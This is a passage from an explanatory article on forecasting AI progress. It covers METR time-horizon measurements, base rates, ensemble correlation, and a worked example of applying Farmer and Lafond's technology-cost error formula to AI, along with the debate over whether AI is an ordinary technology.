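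Cotra used growth as her base rate in January 2026, and her forecast was still too low. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, came out only two and a half months after the five-hour model. If both figures are right, the horizon was doubling every two months.

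Ordinary base rates are still useful for AI questions about laws, lawsuits or company mergers. Sempere shows how to use several at once, using the example of someone founding a company. The founder could look up the success rates of start-ups, of all new businesses and of companies that friends have started, then estimate the chance of each step separately. He thinks AI questions would be more useful if they were tied to decisions in this way, such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed.

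### Which AI forecasts can people score often?

A weather service that issues ten-day forecasts can run 365 tests in a decade without any of them overlapping. Someone who issues three-year AI forecasts can run three. AI forecasters therefore need quantities that change quickly, and a few are available:

| Quantity | How often new figures have appeared | Main problem for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About monthly | Current models exceed the reliable range |
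| Agents' success on OpenAI's research tasks | Every few months | The company sets the tasks and estimates the results |
| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | At least two months in a row | Spending can rise without more progress |
| Date when AI can replace the best researchers | Once, if ever | No repeats, and people disagree about the definition |

METR added new models to its dashboard 15 times between March 2025 and May 2026. It warns that the dashboard is not a complete record of the most capable models, and several prominent ones, including GPT-5.5, still had no time horizon in May 2026. Testing a model usually takes at least one or two weeks. A model's time horizon also depends on which version of the tasks METR uses. GPT-5's was two hours 18 minutes on the old set and three hours 34 minutes on the new one, so a forecast of three hours would have been too high or too low depending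 on the set.

OpenAI has published figures that could be used to score forecasts monthly. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, about twice September's. OpenAI says AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research. If they did, forecasters could soon build a track record of predicting a quantity that matters a great deal for longer-range forecasts.

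Naik recommended starting such records early but did not think this was urgent for AI, because the information seemed unlikely to disappear. Some of it is now hard to recover, because METR can't rerun older models that developers have withdrawn.

For distant questions, Sempere describes what he calls a "Faustian bargain", in which forecasters answer both short-term and long-term questions, and their long-term answers get more weight if their short-term ones turn out to be accurate. But habits that work on short-term questions may not work on long-term ones. He also mentions asking one group to predict what another will forecast a year from now. This can be scored sooner, but it tests whether people can predict an opinion rather than the event itself.

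Inconsistent definitions also make AI progress harder to forecast. Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Forecasters can ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as researchers at CSET, a policy institute, have proposed. This takes more work than asking one question and only partly solves the problem.

### Are the forecasts independent?

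In all five Makridakis competitions, combining forecasts improved accuracy. The winner of the Walmart contest, an undergraduate in South Korea, averaged the forecasts of six models for each product. Three of the models used their own earlier predictions as inputs, which made them more accurate on average but less stable than the other three. He weighted all six equally, which made the combined forecast both accurate and stable.

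As with the forecasting bots, averaging helps less when errors are correlated. Averaging five equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by 40% if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 8% if it is 0.8.

Several prominent AI forecasts are probably closer to the second case. METR (2026) describes a model, built by one of its researchers, for forecasting when AI will carry out almost all AI research. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that either is right. The AI Futures Project has also relied heavily on METR's measurements. Witkin quotes the project as calling these measurements "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

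The AI Futures model also simulates many futures with different settings, as a weather ensemble does. But all the simulations use the same account of how AI progress works, so varying the settings cannot reveal a cause that the account leaves out. The group's newer forecasts, based on company revenue and programmers' speed, add a better kind of variety. The forecasts may still all be wrong at the same time, since revenue, programming speed and benchmark scores depend on the same few companies.

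Meteorologists can also check whether an ensemble's spread is right by counting how often the weather falls outside its range over a few hundred forecasts. AI forecasters can compare an ensemble for 2030 with only one outcome, so they will learn little about whether its spread was right.

### Applying the cost formula to AI

AI forecasters could use Farmer and Lafond's error formula to add the error bars that METR's chart lacks. The calculation below is only an illustration, because Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, and even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied, progressed more slowly than AI time horizons have.

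Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes in the time horizon, which doubles every seven months, and wants to look three years ahead.

1. Convert the doubling time into yearly growth in the natural logarithm: ln 2 × 12/7 = 1.19. For DNA sequencing, the figure was 0.84.
2. Estimate the volatility from the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across technologies: 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92.
3. Put m = 6, τ = 3 and θ = 0.63 into the error formula. The part for the horizon and the length of the record is 3 + 3²/6 = 4.5, and the standard deviation is

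0.92 × √((−1.26 + 2.45 × 4.5) / 1.40) = 2.4

The middle forecast for three years ahead is a 35-fold increase, and the range within one standard deviation is about threefold to 400-fold. The standard deviation is 2.4 log units, which is about two years of progress at the trend rate of 1.19 log units a year. After three years, AI could easily be where the trend would have put it after one year or after five.

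The answer depends heavily on the volatility. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve that is straight when both axes are logarithmic. It explains less of the variation than the straight line (73% against 87%), but DNA sequencing strongly influences the line, and the next two fastest technologies, hard disks and transistors, were much steadier than the line predicts. The forecaster could also assume that AI has the same ratio of volatility to growth as DNA sequencing. The results are:

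| Basis for the volatility | Volatility | One standard deviation after three years | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve on logarithmic axes | 0.57 | a factor of 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Straight line | 0.92 | a factor of 11 | 2.1 |
| Same ratio as DNA sequencing | 1.17 | a factor of 22 | 2.6 |

Even the narrowest of these ranges is much wider than the one implied by METR's confidence interval, in which horizons grow between 30-fold (doubling every 223 days) and 109-fold (doubling every 162 days) in three years. With the straight-line volatility, the formula's 95% range runs from a fall of about 70% to a 4,000-fold rise.

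The lower end of that range can't be right for the best horizon so far, because a record never falls. The formula still gives about a 7% chance of a fall. Costs can go up as well as down, so Farmer and Lafond had no reason to rule out a reversal. Their formula also assumes a constant growth rate, which AI does not seem to have had.

METR's measurements allow a rough check on whether such wide ranges are reasonable. On its January 2026 tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 39 minutes two years later. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about eight times that projection.

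The forecast missed by 2.1 log units. With the straight-line volatility, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.8 for a two-year forecast, so a miss of this size would be ordinary. With the lower volatility, the standard deviation is 1.1 and the miss would be unusual. The test favors the forecast because the seven-month trend includes data from 2024 and 2025. But on METR's older tasks, the same forecast would have been too low by only a factor of three, so much of the apparent miss depends on how METR measured the models.

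In Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, the top of her middle 60% range was 2.7 times the bottom. For one year ahead, the formula gives a ratio of 2.8 with the lower volatility and 5.3 with the straight line. Her range was therefore about as wide as the record of other technologies justifies, but only with the lower volatility, which is the more optimistic reading of that record.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

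AI now helps to produce better AI, and this difference most limits what forecasters can borrow from other fields. Solar panels were not used to design better panels, so the cost records contain no example of this feedback. The second-largest limit is AI's short and changing record, which restricts how far forecasters can test any borrowed method. The reactions of companies and governments also limit borrowing, but less, because economists and epidemiologists have long worked with subjects that react.

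Some people think these differences are exaggerated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", was not surprised that AI models did poorly on METR's more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America. Naam argues that forecasters should now revise their forecasting models because they built them before they had data from real workplaces.

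Farmer and Lafond's results give this view some support. Every technology in their sample had its own history, and the trends of several clearly changed, but the changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Farmer and Lafond also cite evidence that computers have improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, so an accelerating trend would not by itself make AI unique. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity.

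Evidence since then gives less support to the view that AI is an ordinary technology. METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) adds that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Either employees greatly overestimate the benefit, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits how much it improves the models, as would also happen with an ordinary technology.

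For shorter forecasts the disagreement may not matter much. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, while another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last. After one year, the second forecast is only about 5% higher. After three years it is 3.3 times as high, which is well within one standard deviation, a factor of 11 calculated from ordinary technologies. After five years it is more than 900 times as high, while one standard deviation is a factor of about 36.
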